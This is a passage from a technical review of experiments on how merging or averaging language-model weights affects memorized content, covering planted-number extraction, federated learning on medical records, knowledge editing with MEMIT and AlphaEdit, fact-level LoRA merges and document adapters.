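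When Zaman and colleagues repeated the memorization test with BERT, the results showed why a comparison with siblings is needed. The average of four copies scored 0.23 on A's articles, against 0.15 for A's copy (lower is better), so by the simple calculation it kept 90% of A's advantage over the base model. But copies that were never trained on A's articles scored 0.25, which is 88% of the same advantage. Nearly all of the average's gain therefore came from learning to predict news text in general.

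Zaman and colleagues suggest using the effect to protect privacy, by splitting a dataset among several models and merging them. When they tested this with the total amount of data held constant, using more models reduced memorization of unshared articles but worsened prediction of unseen ones, because each model had less to learn from. The method is not enough on its own to protect sensitive data such as hospital records, since merging N models dilutes what each one memorized by a factor of N, which leaves a substantial trace unless N is large.

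All these tests measure likelihood, and the parents probably couldn't have recited much. A ratio of 0.22 implies a perplexity of about 5 on A's own articles, so a typical token had a probability of about one in five. The results show how plain averaging affected raised probabilities in two small, old models. Testing whether merging loses exact recall would require a parent that can recite text.

### Averaging a model with its own base

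Pandey, in *Cheap Forgetting* (2026), started with such a parent. Pandey fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B, a language model with about a billion parameters, using a LoRA adapter and a training text that contained 100 planted 16-digit numbers. The resulting model gave up 97% of them. Pandey then moved its weights back towards the base model:

θ(α) = (1 − α)θ₀ + αθ_A = θ₀ + ατ_A

At α = 0.5, extraction fell to 0%.

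Setting α to 0.5 is the same as averaging A's copy with a second parent that has learned nothing. The second parent's update is zero, so it can't interfere with A's, and any loss must come from shrinking A's update (dilution). When both parents are trained, dilution and interference occur together. Running both merges on the same planted numbers could separate them, because the difference in recall would be the effect of the second parent's update.

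A complete loss at one half is surprising, because under the threshold model random digits have a small gap to overcome and should be among the content most likely to survive. One explanation is that the model has to get all sixteen digits right. If each digit independently had a 75% chance of remaining the top choice, the whole number would survive only 1% of the time, so the extraction rate could be zero even if most individual digits were still correct. Another explanation is that recall depends on matching changes in several layers. Unlike the extraction rate, the rank of each correct digit would help to decide between these explanations.

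Pandey also compared scaling with early stopping, which ends training before the model has memorized as much. At about the same loss on held-out text (2.25), the scaled model reproduced 7% of the numbers and the early-stopped model reproduced 71%. Scaling down a finished update evidently removes exact strings much more effectively than training less.

The experiment provides less evidence about whether skills survive. The held-out loss was 2.39 with the full adapter and 2.20 at half scale, the same as for the base model. Fine-tuning had made general prediction worse and scaling reversed that, so on this measure there was no new skill to preserve. *Understanding Overadaptation in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Hao et al., 2025) reports that interpolating between pretrained and fine-tuned weights significantly improves performance, which suggests that some useful learning survives scaling.

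### Wrong labels that every parent has seen

So far, content that all the parents learned has survived averaging. Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues (2024), in *WARM*, found an exception in reward models, which score a language model's answers. Reward models learn from pairs of answers in which someone has marked the better one. Some of these labels are wrong, and a reward model can memorize them. Ramé and colleagues fine-tuned several reward models from a shared pretrained network on the same preference data, changing the order of the examples and settings such as the learning rate. Averaging the weights reduced the memorization of wrong labels, while running each model separately and averaging the predictions did not.

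In a linear model these two methods would give identical results, so the difference must come from nonlinearity. Ramé and colleagues explain that each run memorizes the wrong labels in its own way, while the mechanisms that predict well are the same across runs. They argue that weight averaging keeps only these common mechanisms.

This qualifies the first hypothesis of Zaman and colleagues. Every parent had seen the same wrong labels, and the memory still faded, so the parents must learn shared information in compatible ways for it to survive merging. The 1,000 shared news articles did survive in GPT-2, perhaps because those three copies used the same training settings, or because a wrong label contradicts the rest of the data and each run has to store it in its own way. If two hospitals both recorded the same unusual reaction, the averaged model may therefore recall it less reliably than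 the margin arithmetic suggests.

### Repeated averaging in federated learning

Hospitals that can't share records sometimes use federated learning. Each hospital, called a client, trains a copy of a common model on its own data, and a server averages the copies and sends the result back for another round. The first round is an ordinary merge, but later rounds start from the averaged model, so gains can add up across rounds. Suppose one round of training on A's note raises the margin by g in A's copy. With three clients, the first average keeps g/3. Every copy starts the next round with that gain, so the next average keeps it in full and adds roughly another g/3. After five rounds, the linear model predicts a total gain of 5g/3, more than A's copy had after its first round.

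Bossy, Vignoud and colleagues (2025) ran almost exactly this experiment in *Mitigating Unintended Memorization with LoRA in Federated Learning for LLMs*. Three clients trained on different sets of medical questions with real patient records mixed in, some of them repeated ten times. After five rounds, the researchers tested whether they could extract 50-token passages from the records in a single try. Before training, the models had reproduced fewer than 0.06% of these passages.

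Memorization rose with every round, as expected from the arithmetic. It was usually lower than when one model was trained centrally on all the data, which agrees with a 2021 study of a much smaller network. Llama 2 7B was an exception and memorized slightly more under federated training. Bossy and colleagues still call the rates under full fine-tuning "alarmingly high". Training LoRA adapters instead reduced memorization by up to a factor of ten, with little loss of accuracy on medical questions.

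Part of that reduction comes from the adapters' low rank rather than from merging. In central training, a model with a rank-16 adapter reproduced 0.3% of the repeated records word for word, while one with a rank-1,024 adapter reproduced 50%. If a merge of low-rank adapters reproduces no memorized text, its parents may have been able to reproduce almost none either.

Udsa, Udomcharoenchaikit and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Cross-Client Memorization of Training Data in Large Language Models*, found that federated averaging did not clearly reduce memorization. They trained a 3-billion-parameter model with three clients for three rounds, then compared its output with the training text using a plagiarism detector that counts paraphrases and similar ideas as well as exact copies. The match rate was higher with federated averaging than with central training, at 4.0% versus 3.4% for dialogue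 and 2.9% versus 2.2% for question answering. Udsa and colleagues think earlier studies found a reduction because those studies planted canaries, which are unlike the rest of the training data, whereas their own test uses ordinary training text.

That may be right, but the detector could also be picking up stock phrases. In the dialogue task, prompts from one client's data produced text matching that client's data 1.53% of the time and another client's data 1.45% of the time, so most of the matches are weak evidence of memory of a particular source. The difference was much clearer in summarization, at 0.34% against 0.05%, and federated averaging reduced the overall rate for that task from 0.56% to 0.43%.

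## Experiments with single facts

The GPT-2 results are averages over thousands of tokens, so they don't show whether a merged model still answers a particular question correctly. Other experiments test each fact separately. They range from merges of 51 parents that learned one fact each to merges of two parents that learned over a hundred each, and the results depend heavily on the number of parents.

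### One fact per parent

Rahamim and colleagues built parent models that each stored one extra fact. They started with 1,931 questions from PopQA, a collection of questions about named people, places and things, and made each multiple-choice by adding seven answers taken from other questions. Their base model, Llama-3.2-3B, answered 1,107 correctly. For each of the other 824, they trained a LoRA adapter on passages from the Wikipedia page about the question's subject. They kept the 639 adapters that corrected the model's answer.

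They then merged each adapter with M others, picked at random, and asked its question again. After N merges with different partners, the adapter's mergeability score is

S = (1/N) Σᵢ f(θ₀ + τᵢ)

where τᵢ is the combined update in trial i, and f is 1 if the merged model answers correctly and 0 if it doesn't. They used 50 partners and five or ten trials, so a fact that scored 0.8 in five trials survived four of them.

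Some facts survive merging more reliably than others. If all facts were equally likely to survive, their scores would differ only by chance. With a survival rate of 30%, for example, about 17% of facts would fail all five trials and only 0.2% would pass all five. The actual scores did not follow this pattern. With 10 partners instead of 50, fewer facts scored zero.

Multiple choice tests whether the model ranks the right answer above seven others, which is easier than writing the answer unaided. The base model got every one of these questions wrong, so a merge that completely erased an adapter would score 0, not the 12.5% expected from random guessing. Some of the 639 selected adapters may have corrected their question by chance, without teaching the model the fact. If training had only shuffled the model's preferences at random, about 103 of the 824 questions would still have come out right.

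### Which facts survive

Rahamim and colleagues measure the gap as the probability of the base model's most probable answer minus that of the right answer. Facts with higher scores started with a smaller gap, and training raised the probability of their right answers by more, as the margin arithmetic predicts. Scores were almost unrelated to the size of an adapter's update (a correlation of 0.10) or the length of the training passages. The link between scores and the gap also appeared in a second model, Qwen-2.5-3B, including when the researchers trained all of its weights instead of an adapter.

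To test whether a fact's survival depends on its merge partners, Rahamim and colleagues merged perfect-scoring facts with groups of low-, middle- and high-scoring partners. The perfect scorers did about equally well in every group, while the partners did better the higher their own scores were. The researchers conclude that mergeability is mainly a property of the update itself. The results support this for partners with different scores, but the researchers did not vary how closely related the partners' subjects were. A fact about one patient might survive a merge with fifty unrelated facts but be lost in a merge with one about a patient with a similar name. The perfect scorers had also already survived merges with several random sets of partners, so they were the facts least likely to show an effect.

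Most of these merges used KNOTS, a method that rewrites the adapters in a common set of directions before combining them. When Rahamim and colleagues compared it with TIES and plain averaging on the Qwen model, averaging produced the most facts with a perfect score. This is surprising because an average of 51 adapters keeps only 1/51 of each update, so a fact with a gain of 3 would need a gap below 0.06 to survive. Rahamim and colleagues suggest that methods for resolving conflicts between updates preserve fewer facts perfectly in exchange for better merging overall.

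Many of these facts may also not have depended on their own adapter. An average of 50 random partners changes little from one trial to the next. If the right and wrong answers to a question are almost equally likely, and that average happens to favour the right one, it will do so in almost every trial, and the fact will get a perfect score whether or not its own adapter is included. This would explain why almost every fact scored 0 or 1 under averaging, and why the link with the gap disappeared for these adapters. Merging the 50 partners without the fact's own adapter would test this, but Rahamim and colleagues did not run that comparison. Until someone does, the perfect scores are weak evidence that averaging preserves individual facts.

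### Whole tasks and a weighted merge

Rahamim and colleagues repeated the experiment with adapters trained on whole language tasks. They used 81 tasks on which the adapter reached at least 99% accuracy, with ten partners per merge and Mistral-7B-Instruct as the base model. The score was now the merged model's average accuracy on the task. Scores were higher on tasks that the base model already did well.

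This result is weaker evidence about retention than the single-fact result, because the base model's accuracy contributes to the score. Suppose the base model gets 90% on one task and 10% on another. If merging completely erased both adapters, the tasks would score 0.9 and 0.1, and the scores would correlate perfectly with base accuracy. Measuring the drop in accuracy doesn't help, since the drops would also depend on base accuracy, at about 9 and 89 points. Measuring the share of the parent's advantage over the base model that survives merging would separate retention from prior ability. The single-fact experiment avoids the problem because the base model failed every question.

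The tasks with the lowest scores, below 0.2, also had the largest updates, with an average size of 1.15, compared with 0.57 to 0.73 in the other groups. This fits the argument that training a parent for too long can harm a merge, although update size did not predict whether single facts survived.

Rahamim and colleagues used the link with base accuracy to design a weighted average that gives more weight to tasks the base model does badly:

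wᵢ = exp((1 − accᵢ)/T) / Σⱼ exp((1 − accⱼ)/T)

Here accᵢ is the base model's accuracy on task i, and T controls how unequal the weights are. With T = 0.5, two tasks with base accuracies of 10% and 90% would get weights of 0.83 and 0.17. In a trial with four tasks, the two tasks that the base model did badly on kept more of their accuracy than they did with equal weights, and the other two lost little or nothing.

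The weights still sum to one, so the method shifts dilution to the updates that are harmed less by it, without reducing the total. It would not help two hospitals whose records are equally unknown to the base model, because each hospital's update would get a weight of one half.

### Merging edited models

An engineer can also put facts into a model without training on documents. Knowledge editing computes a weight change that makes the model give a chosen answer to a chosen question. It treats a weight matrix as a store of keys and values, as in the example of the two patients with similar names. To edit many facts at once, let the columns of K be the keys of the new facts and the columns of R the changes needed in the output. A common method, MEMIT, makes the update

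Δ = R Kᵀ (C + K Kᵀ)⁻¹

where C summarizes the keys of existing knowledge and limits the damage to it.

In *CollabEdit*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) divided 5,000 edits among ten copies of a model and merged the copies. Most of the edits in their main benchmark replace a true answer with a false one, so the base model strongly favours a different answer. The table gives the percentage of edits that succeeded.

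| Model | GPT2-XL | GPT-J |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 21.5 | 14.8 |
| Ten copies merged with TIES | 27.2 | 31.0 |
| Ten copies averaged | 33.1 | 54.7 |
| Ten copies merged by task arithmetic | 61.7 | 73.3 |
| Ten copies merged with matched weights | 89.7 | 99.1 |
| All 5,000 edits made in one model | 89.7 | 99.3 |

Averaging kept 17% of the joint model's advantage over the unedited model in GPT2-XL and 47% in GPT-J. Task arithmetic kept 59% and 69%. But on a second benchmark, of ordinary questions, averaging did better than task arithmetic in GPT-J.

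The matched weights almost entirely remove the loss. Zheng and colleagues multiply each parent's update by a matrix before adding:

Δ_merged = Σᵢ Δᵢ (C + KᵢKᵢᵀ)(C + Σⱼ KⱼKⱼᵀ)⁻¹

The first bracket cancels the division that used only the parent's keys, and the second divides by the keys of all the parents together, as joint editing would.

An example with single numbers shows how averaging and adding updates differ from joint editing. Suppose C = 1 and two parents each edit one fact with a key of 1, needing output changes of R_A and R_B. The parents' separate updates are R_A/2 and R_B/2, while joint editing gives (R_A + R_B)/3. Adding the two updates gives (R_A + R_B)/2, which is 50% too large, and averaging them gives (R_A + R_B)/4, which is 25% too small. If C were 100, adding would be almost exactly right and averaging would give about half of what is needed. This agrees with Zheng and colleagues'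 finding that simple merges fall further behind joint editing as the number of edits grows.

In *FedAlphaEdit*, Sugawara and Okada (2026) tested merging with a different editor, AlphaEdit, which restricts each update to directions that existing knowledge barely uses. They made 500 edits in each of ten copies of GPT-2 XL and varied the scale of the summed updates. They also asked the model questions about related subjects to see how often it kept its original answer.

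| Merge | Edits that succeeded | Related answers left unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| Average (scale 0.1) | 31.2% | 77.2% |
| Sum at scale 0.5 | 55.2% | 55.0% |
| Full sum (scale 1) | 51.2% | 51.1% |
| Weights matched to this editor | 94.7% | 66.4% |
| Joint editing | 97.1% | 64.4% |

The small scale leaves most edits too weak, and the large ones damage other answers without making the edits take effect. None of the three scales performs nearly as well as joint editing. Since one model can hold nearly all 5,000 edits, the losses come from how the copies are combined, not a lack of capacity.

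The number of copies matters too. Sugawara and Okada merged AlphaEdit updates using weights that were designed for MEMIT and don't fit AlphaEdit. Merging ten copies this way reached only 79.7%, but merging two copies with 500 edits each reached 99.8%, the same as making all 1,000 edits in one model. They tried plain averaging only with ten copies, so the two-copy result shows that two sets of edits can survive a merge together, but not that they would survive plain averaging.

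These matched merges also require sharing a summary of each parent's keys, KᵢKᵢᵀ or a version of it, along with the parents' weights. Zheng and colleagues argue that the edits would be hard to reconstruct from this summary. Sugawara and Okada warn that if a parent has only a few edits, someone could recover the key directions from the summary, up to their sign. The hospitals' privacy officer might therefore object to sharing it, even though it contains no patient records.

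Matching the parents' weights does not settle their disagreements about facts. Zheng and colleagues tested 1,000 pairs of edits that gave different answers to the same question, and the answer they wanted to keep prevailed in only 37% of cases. They raised this to 77.6% by choosing one edit from each pair and adding related facts to support it, which requires someone to decide which parent is right.

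### Two parents with different facts

In *In-Cell Learning*, Liu, Lu and colleagues (2026) merged parents that had learned from sentences, including merges of exactly two parents. Their method starts with a compressed model that stores each weight as one of sixteen values multiplied by a scale. A range of weights rounds to each stored value, and an update can move a weight anywhere within that range without changing the published file. In a merge of K parents, each parent can train within 1/K of the available width, so the sum of their updates always stays within the range.

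The experiment used 291 real facts, including drug approvals, lottery draws and rocket launches. One parent learned the 108 drug approvals, and the other learned the remaining 183 facts. The base model, Qwen3-1.7B, answered 1.6% of the 507 test questions correctly. The model had to write each answer itself, and no question was the beginning of a training sentence.

The table shows how much the parents recalled of their own facts before the merge, how much the merged model recalled of all the facts, and how much it recalled from the parent whose facts it retained least.

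| Parents | Training and merging | Before | After | Worst-off parent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Full width, averaged | 94.4% | 20.5% | 20.1% |
| 2 | Full width, TIES | 94.4% | 25.6% | 18.8% |
| 2 | Full width, larger change wins at each weight | 94.4% | 47.3% | 22.2% |
| 2 | Full width, added, excess clipped | 94.4% | 62.3% | 50.9% |
| 2 | Half width, added | 92.1% | 67.1% | 60.8% |
| 2 | Half width, inert, added | 92.9% | 86.6% | 82.7% |
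| 4 | Quarter width, added | 94.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 4 | Quarter width, inert, added | 93.6% | 50.7% | 2.6% |
| 8 | One-eighth width, inert, added | 94.2% | 2.4% | 0.0% |

Plain averaging lost more than three-quarters of the facts the parents could recall. In the linear model, this means most of the parents' facts had gains of less than twice their gaps. A single update trained on the whole corpus recalled an average of 93.3% of the facts over three runs, so one model could store both sets.

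The sum of two half-width updates kept 67.1% of the facts, while the average of two full-width updates kept 20.5%, even though the two methods can move the weights equally far. A parent trained within half the width has to learn its facts at the strength they will have in the merged model, whereas averaging halves each update after training. Planning the merge before training the parents can therefore avoid this dilution.

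The remaining problem is interference. The best result, 86.6%, needed an extra term in the training loss that penalizes an update for changing the model's output on unrelated text, here general passages from Wikipedia. Liu and colleagues call the resulting updates inert. The extra term reduced each update's effect on the other parent's questions about tenfold, from 1.27 to 0.12 nats (which here measure how far a probability distribution has shifted). The merged model also predicted other text almost as well as the base model, with a perplexity of 29.6 against 28.7 on a separate benchmark, compared with 106 without the extra term.

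With four parents, even inert training did not preserve every parent's facts. The parents had 508, 432, 156 and 68 training sentences, with four sentences per fact. The merged model recalled 56% of the facts from each of the two larger parents, but only 3% of the roughly 39 facts from the third and 24% of the roughly 17 from the smallest. All the parents made the same number of passes over their data, so those with less data took far fewer training steps and may have ended up with smaller margins. If so, merging a small clinic's model with a large hospital's could lose most of the clinic's records even when both models are given equal weight.

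### Interference without shared weights

Liu and colleagues also tested whether interference happens because parents change the same weights. They trained alternate layers in two parents, so the merged model contained every change in full. On the real facts, recall still fell from 94.0% to 69.4%.

The loss was more severe with invented biographies, in which every parent's sentences had the same form and only the people and their details differed. One parent recalled 35% of its facts before the merge and the other 39%, but the merged model recalled only 23% of the first parent's facts and 15% of the second's. With four parents, recall fell to about chance. Training had changed a separate set of weights in each parent, so the interference must arise as signals pass through the network, as the example of the patients with overlapping keys suggests.

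Another measurement by Liu and colleagues supports this explanation. They attached one parent's update at a time and measured how much it changed the model's answers. With four parents trained on the biographies, an update changed the answers to its own parent's questions by 5.7 nats and the answers to other parents' questions by 5.1. The updates therefore responded to the form of the question almost as strongly as to the person it named.

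Two hospitals that merged their models would probably face the same problem. Their notes might follow the same template and differ only in the patients. In the real corpus, one parent was trained on medicine and the other on lotteries, sport and rockets, so the two sets of questions looked quite different. If the hospitals' notes are that similar, the results for the biographies are a better guide to the outcome than the 86.6% for real facts.

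### Attempts to repair the losses

None of the fixes that Liu and colleagues applied after training worked well on the biographies. Two parents recalled 56% of their own facts, but averaging them produced a model that recalled only 26%. The best alternative, keeping the larger change at each weight, reached 33%. TIES did worse than averaging, at 22%, and DARE reached 29% but made the model worse at predicting other text.

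Inert training, which had worked well on the real facts, also failed here. The researchers penalized changes on sentences that used the biography template but named people whom no parent had learned about. This reduced the effect on the other parent's questions from about 4 nats to 0.5, but the merged models recalled only 6% to 14% of the facts. The parents had learned the smallest changes that gave the right answers, so any further weakening lost those answers. The researchers also tried removing from each update the directions most used by the other parents' inputs. Because the biographies shared a template, this removed the directions a parent needed for its own facts, and it learned only 7% of those facts.

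Training the parents in rounds and averaging them after each one, as in federated learning, kept more facts than a single average with the same total amount of training. Two parents kept 33% of the biographies after three rounds, and four parents kept 28%, twice as much as from a single average. On the real facts, two parents reached 79.7% in three rounds and four parents reached 77.7% in six, with 70.4% for the lowest-scoring of the four. Between averages, each parent's training can repair those of its facts that the last average damaged, so these results don't show what a single merge of finished models would keep.

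### How the results apply to two parents

Rahamim et al. and Liu et al. seem to disagree about averaging. It gave the largest number of perfect scores in one experiment and the lowest recall of the two-parent merges in the other, but the experiments differ in almost every respect.

| | Rahamim and colleagues | Liu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Parents in the main merges | 51 | 2, 4 and 8 |
| Facts per parent | 1 | 108 and 183 in the merge of two |
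| Main way of merging | KNOTS | Adding |
| Test | Choose among eight answers | Write the answer |
| Base model's score on the tested facts | 0%, by selection | 1.6% |

The test format alone could explain much of the disagreement. With eight options, a slight shift in probability can move the right answer from second to first, but a model that writes its own answer must give the right words a higher probability than any other response. The count of perfect scores also doesn't show how many facts averaging erased completely. And with 51 parents, a merged model's correct answer may come from the combined effect of the other parents.

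Liu and colleagues' two-parent merge is the most direct evidence on merging exactly two models, because it tests free recall of facts that the base model lacked. Its 20.5% result from averaging is the best guide to merging two finished models that were not prepared for merging. The 86.6% result applies only if both parents are trained with restricted updates and on material that looks different.

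The findings of Rahamim and colleagues are less useful for merges of two parents. They report that when they merged only about five adapters, a fact's mergeability score no longer predicted how well it survived. In a small merge, the partners' side effects are smaller and each update keeps a larger share of its strength, so a fact that is lost in a merge of 51 parents could easily survive a merge of two.

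The 20.5% figure comes from one small model whose weight updates had to stay within narrow intervals. Parents whose weights can change more might learn facts with larger margins, so more of those facts could survive averaging.

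## Experiments with whole documents

A model can answer a question about a document by recalling the document or by reading it in the prompt. Pulici and colleagues found that merging affected these two abilities very differently. They took 150 Wikipedia articles, 25 from each of six fields such as medicine and law, and trained a separate LoRA adapter for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on each article. A second language model wrote twelve questions and answers per article. They used eight for training, always together with the article's text, and kept four for testing. Three of the test questions asked for a fact and one was true-or-false. The open-book test used all four, with the article in the prompt, and the cloze test used only the three factual ones.

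### Why an unrelated adapter does well

Using the adapter trained on an article raised the average open-book score for questions about that article from 0.504 to 0.822, where the score measures word overlap with the reference answer and 1 is a perfect match. Cloze recall rose by 0.094 (95% confidence interval 0.056 to 0.134). To compare with unrelated siblings, the researchers asked the same questions using adapters trained on other articles, averaging over five each time.

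The articles' own adapters have an advantage over the base model, and the table shows how much of it each method recovered for collections of 16 to 32 articles. Confidence intervals are in brackets.

| Method | Open-book | Cloze |
|---|---|---|
| Random adapter from outside the collection | 82% (77 to 87) | 2% (−19 to 17) |
| Three kinds of merge | 87–89% | 12–16% (from below 0 to at most 32) |
| Joint training | 99% (93 to 106) | 94% (70 to 139) |

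In these collections, an article's own adapter raised the open-book score by 0.33, and a random adapter raised it by about 0.27. On the cloze test, the article's own adapter raised the score by 0.105, and a random one raised it by about 0.002.

The random adapter does well on the open-book test because all the adapters learned to produce a short answer in the expected form, which helps with any article. Every training example had the same layout, with a text, a question and a short answer, and each adapter went through its eight examples about a thousand times. Adapters trained on the questions and answers without the article's text scored 0.773 open-book, close to the 0.822 of the full adapters, but their cloze recall was 0.132 below the base model's. An adapter can therefore do well on an open-book test while making the model worse at recalling the document. Part of the shared gain may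 also come from adapting to the layout, since the base model had to answer in it instead of its usual chat format.

The shared habit does not help on the cloze test, where there is no text to read. To find out whether the cloze gain comes from the text or the questions used in training, Pulici and colleagues trained some adapters on one article's text with another article's questions. Recall rose by 0.056 for the article that supplied the text and showed no clear change for the one that supplied the questions, so the gain comes from the text.

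### What merging keeps of an article

The three merges were an average of the updates, a correctly scaled average of the adapters' B and A matrices, and TIES. Each produced a single adapter the same size as one parent. With 16 or more articles, the merged adapters kept 12% to 16% of the 0.105 advantage in cloze recall, or less than 0.02. The linear model predicts that they would keep between 1/32 and 1/16 of it, or 3% to 6%. The confidence intervals include both that prediction and zero, so the experiment doesn't show whether the advantage was diluted or completely lost.

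The jointly trained adapter's result rules out a lack of space. That adapter was no bigger and had the same 500 training steps for the whole collection, so each article got at most a sixteenth of the training its own adapter had received. The joint adapter still recovered 94% of the advantage.

The results are much noisier for smaller collections. The next table gives cloze recall divided by the recall of the articles' own adapters, so 1 means no recall was lost.

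| Articles | Mixed fields: random | Mixed fields: averaged updates | Mixed fields: joint | One field: random | One field: averaged updates | One field: joint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.876 | 1.056 | 1.066 | 1.012 | 1.133 | 0.818 |
| 4 | 0.901 | 0.987 | 1.139 | 0.873 | 0.877 | 0.994 |
| 8 | 0.873 | 0.847 | 1.085 | 0.868 | 0.925 | 1.017 |
| 16 | 0.811 | 0.853 | 0.966 | 0.782 | 0.801 | 0.955 |
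| 25 | 0.818 | 0.826 | 0.993 | 0.827 | 0.849 | 1.015 |
| 32 | 0.817 | 0.831 | 1.000 | – | – | – |

When the two articles came from different fields, the averaged adapter recalled slightly more than the articles' own adapters. That is better than the linear model would predict, but each figure in the top row comes from only ten articles and thirty blanks. When both articles came from the same field, even a random adapter outscored the articles' own adapters, so merging had no advantage to preserve. Joint training came last for these same-field pairs, though it leads everywhere else in the table, and Pulici and colleagues have no explanation for this.

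A paired comparison is somewhat more informative because it scores the merge and the random adapter on the same articles. With two articles from different fields, the average of the updates beat the random adapter by 0.170 (interval 0.102 to 0.246). With two from the same field, it led by 0.158, but the interval included zero (−0.067 to 0.382). The differences for different fields and the same field were 0.087 and −0.006 with four articles, and −0.035 and 0.022 with eight. All four of those intervals included zero. Each interval comes from only five or six collections and is probably too narrow. The results for two articles hint that a small merge keeps document content, but they need repeating with many more pairs.

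Across collections of all sizes, the three merges beat the random adapter by 0.043 to 0.052, and the intervals for these differences exclude zero. Joint training beat it by 0.150. The smallest collections probably account for much of the merges' lead, since 11 of the 15 comparisons on collections of 16 or more articles showed no clear difference.

Most of the recall in the table comes from the base model. In the larger collections, the base model alone reached 0.81 of the own adapters' cloze recall, probably because it had seen Wikipedia in pretraining. The experiment therefore measures how training changes access to facts that the model may partly know already. A hospital's records would be different because the model probably wouldn't have seen them.

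### Updates at right angles

These adapters' updates, as mentioned earlier, are nearly orthogonal (mean cosine 0.0066), and none of the 11,175 pairs exceeded 0.013. That makes it easy to work out how much of an average belongs to one article. Its own update enters at 1/N of its size, and the other N − 1 updates together have a size of √(N − 1)/N, so

own part / all other parts = 1 / √(N − 1)

With two articles the two parts are equal. With 25, the other articles' part is about five times as large as the article's own.

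LoRA can produce low cosines even between adapters that learn the same thing, so the low cosine does not show that these adapters learned unrelated things. Each adapter's A matrix starts at random values, and if it stays near them, it confines the update to r random input directions out of d. Two adapters given the same training signal would then have a cosine of about r/d. For r = 8 and d = 4,096 that is 0.002, lower than the cosine Pulici and colleagues measured between different articles. Their adapters had in fact moved towards shared input directions.

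The distance between two updates also did not predict how much merging them would reduce accuracy. Across 200 TIES merges of two adapters, the correlation was close to zero. Pairs from the same field lost slightly more accuracy (0.026) than mixed pairs (0.005). These results agree with the key-and-value argument that orthogonal updates can still interfere.

Removing much of the merged update barely affects open-book scores. To shrink an average of 32 updates back to the size of one adapter, the researchers kept only its eight strongest directions, which held 38% of its squared magnitude. Across all collection sizes, such cuts lowered the open-book score by at most 0.034 of the score achieved by the documents' own adapters.

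### An error that looked like forgetting

In their first runs, Pulici and colleagues mistakenly gave each adapter's own update a weight of 1/N² instead of 1/N. This error made open-book scores decline smoothly as the number of articles grew, from 0.82 of the score of the articles' own adapters with four articles to 0.62 with 32. With the correct weight, the ratios for the same merges were 0.996 and 0.954.

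The base model scored about 0.61 on the same measure, so by 32 articles the faulty merge had almost eliminated the adapters' effect. A shared habit normally survives averaging, but the faulty merge scaled each adapter's contribution by 1/N². Ignoring the mixed products, the N contributions therefore added up to only 1/N of the habit's full strength. The false curve showed this shared reading habit weakening and was unrelated to memory for the articles.

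Another of their errors affected the cloze test directly. They trained the adapters on a base model with 4-bit weights but first tested them on a 16-bit version. Testing them on the 4-bit model lowered the own adapters' cloze gain by 0.045, to the final 0.094. The error from such a mismatch can thus be about half as large as the effect a merging experiment is meant to measure.

### Documents the model had not seen

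In *Where Should a Document Live*, Rakotonirina, Hardalov and colleagues (2026) used company earnings reports (FinQA), IBM support notes (TechQA), fictional patient records (LongHealth), and long stories and articles (QuALITY) instead of Wikipedia. For each document, they trained an adapter on Qwen3-8B, using generated questions, to imitate the answers that model gives with the document in its prompt. At test time, the prompt contained only the question and an instruction.

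For each question, a search system found the k most relevant passages, and the researchers averaged the adapters of the documents containing those passages. There is nothing to merge when k is 1, because a single passage has only one document's adapter. When k is 3, the passages for FinQA and TechQA came from three different documents on average.

| | FinQA | TechQA |
|---|---|---|
| No document and no adapter | 2.9 | 21.1 |
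| Adapter for one retrieved document | 34.5 | 57.4 |
| Average for three retrieved passages | 4.9 | 23.5 |
| One adapter trained on all documents | 13.0 | 40.0 |

The averages kept only 6% to 7% of the single adapter's advantage over the base model, far less than the third that plain dilution would leave. The threshold model can explain this. An earnings question requires exact figures and the right calculation, and a third of the gain may not be enough to get any of the steps right. Interference could also contribute, since company reports look alike and differ mainly in their numbers. The experiment doesn't separate the two effects.

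Joint training kept more, 32% on FinQA and 52% on TechQA, even though its one adapter had to hold 380 reports or 496 support notes, while each merge combined about three. The joint adapter still scored well below individual adapters, whereas in the Wikipedia experiment joint training preserved nearly everything.

Rakotonirina and colleagues also compared four merging methods with five retrieved passages: averaging, joining the adapters' matrices end to end, TIES and DARE. On every dataset, the four scored within about one point of each other. Larger adapters didn't help. The next table shows the results for averaging and the share of the correct adapter's advantage that remained.

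| | Distinct documents merged (mean) | No document | Correct document's adapter | Average for five passages | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FinQA (calculation) | 5.0 | 2.9 | 49.0 | 5.1 | 5% |
| TechQA (free answer) | 4.9 | 21.1 | 74.3 | 21.7 | 1% |
| LongHealth (five options) | 2.5 | 37.5 | 75.3 | 51.2 | 36% |
| QuALITY (four options) | 2.2 | 43.6 | 73.7 | 56.0 | 41% |

The two multiple-choice sets kept far more of the advantage, possibly for two reasons. Choosing among options is easier than producing an answer, and the passages came from fewer documents, so some questions involved only one adapter and no merge. The QuALITY results with ten passages suggest that the second reason matters a lot. The questions and options were the same, but the passages came from 4.8 documents on average, and the score fell to 44.2, leaving about 2% of the advantage.

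These losses come from combining the documents in the weights. The same study tested cartridges, which store each document as a block of precomputed attention states that the model attends to along with the prompt. These blocks can be placed side by side without averaging. On TechQA, cartridges scored 70.7 with one retrieved passage and 70.9 with ten.

### More favourable results

Some researchers have reported success with merged document memories. The best-known case is Parametric RAG, which Su and colleagues proposed in 2025. Ordinary retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) searches for relevant documents and puts them in the prompt. Parametric RAG instead trains an adapter for each document in advance and merges the adapters of the documents it retrieves. According to Rakotonirina and colleagues, Su and colleagues reported that it answered more accurately and faster than ordinary RAG.

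This is plain weight merging, but the evidence that the merged weights hold the documents is weak. Rakotonirina and colleagues object that the test documents were short Wikipedia passages that the model had probably seen before. Tang and colleagues (2025) re-tested the method and found it did not consistently beat ordinary RAG. Citing that work, Pulici and colleagues report that the adapters had scored well on word overlap because their answers were short and formulaic. The most successful version also put the documents in the prompt, so its answers could have come from there rather than from the weights.

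Tang and colleagues checked for a general question-answering habit by comparing the method with a generic adapter trained on 400 pooled examples. They concluded that most of the gain was specific to the documents. Pulici and colleagues found the same on their cloze test but the opposite on their open-book test. Their control adapters had the same kind of training as the adapters under test, so they probably measure the shared habit better than a single generic adapter does.

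*MEMO* (Quek, Lee and colleagues, 2026) merged two parents. Each was a full copy of Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, fine-tuned on about 640,000 generated questions and answers from its half of a collection of ten books and film scripts. A second model receives the user's question, asks the merged model a series of simpler questions and uses the replies to write an answer. The table gives accuracy for two choices of this second model.

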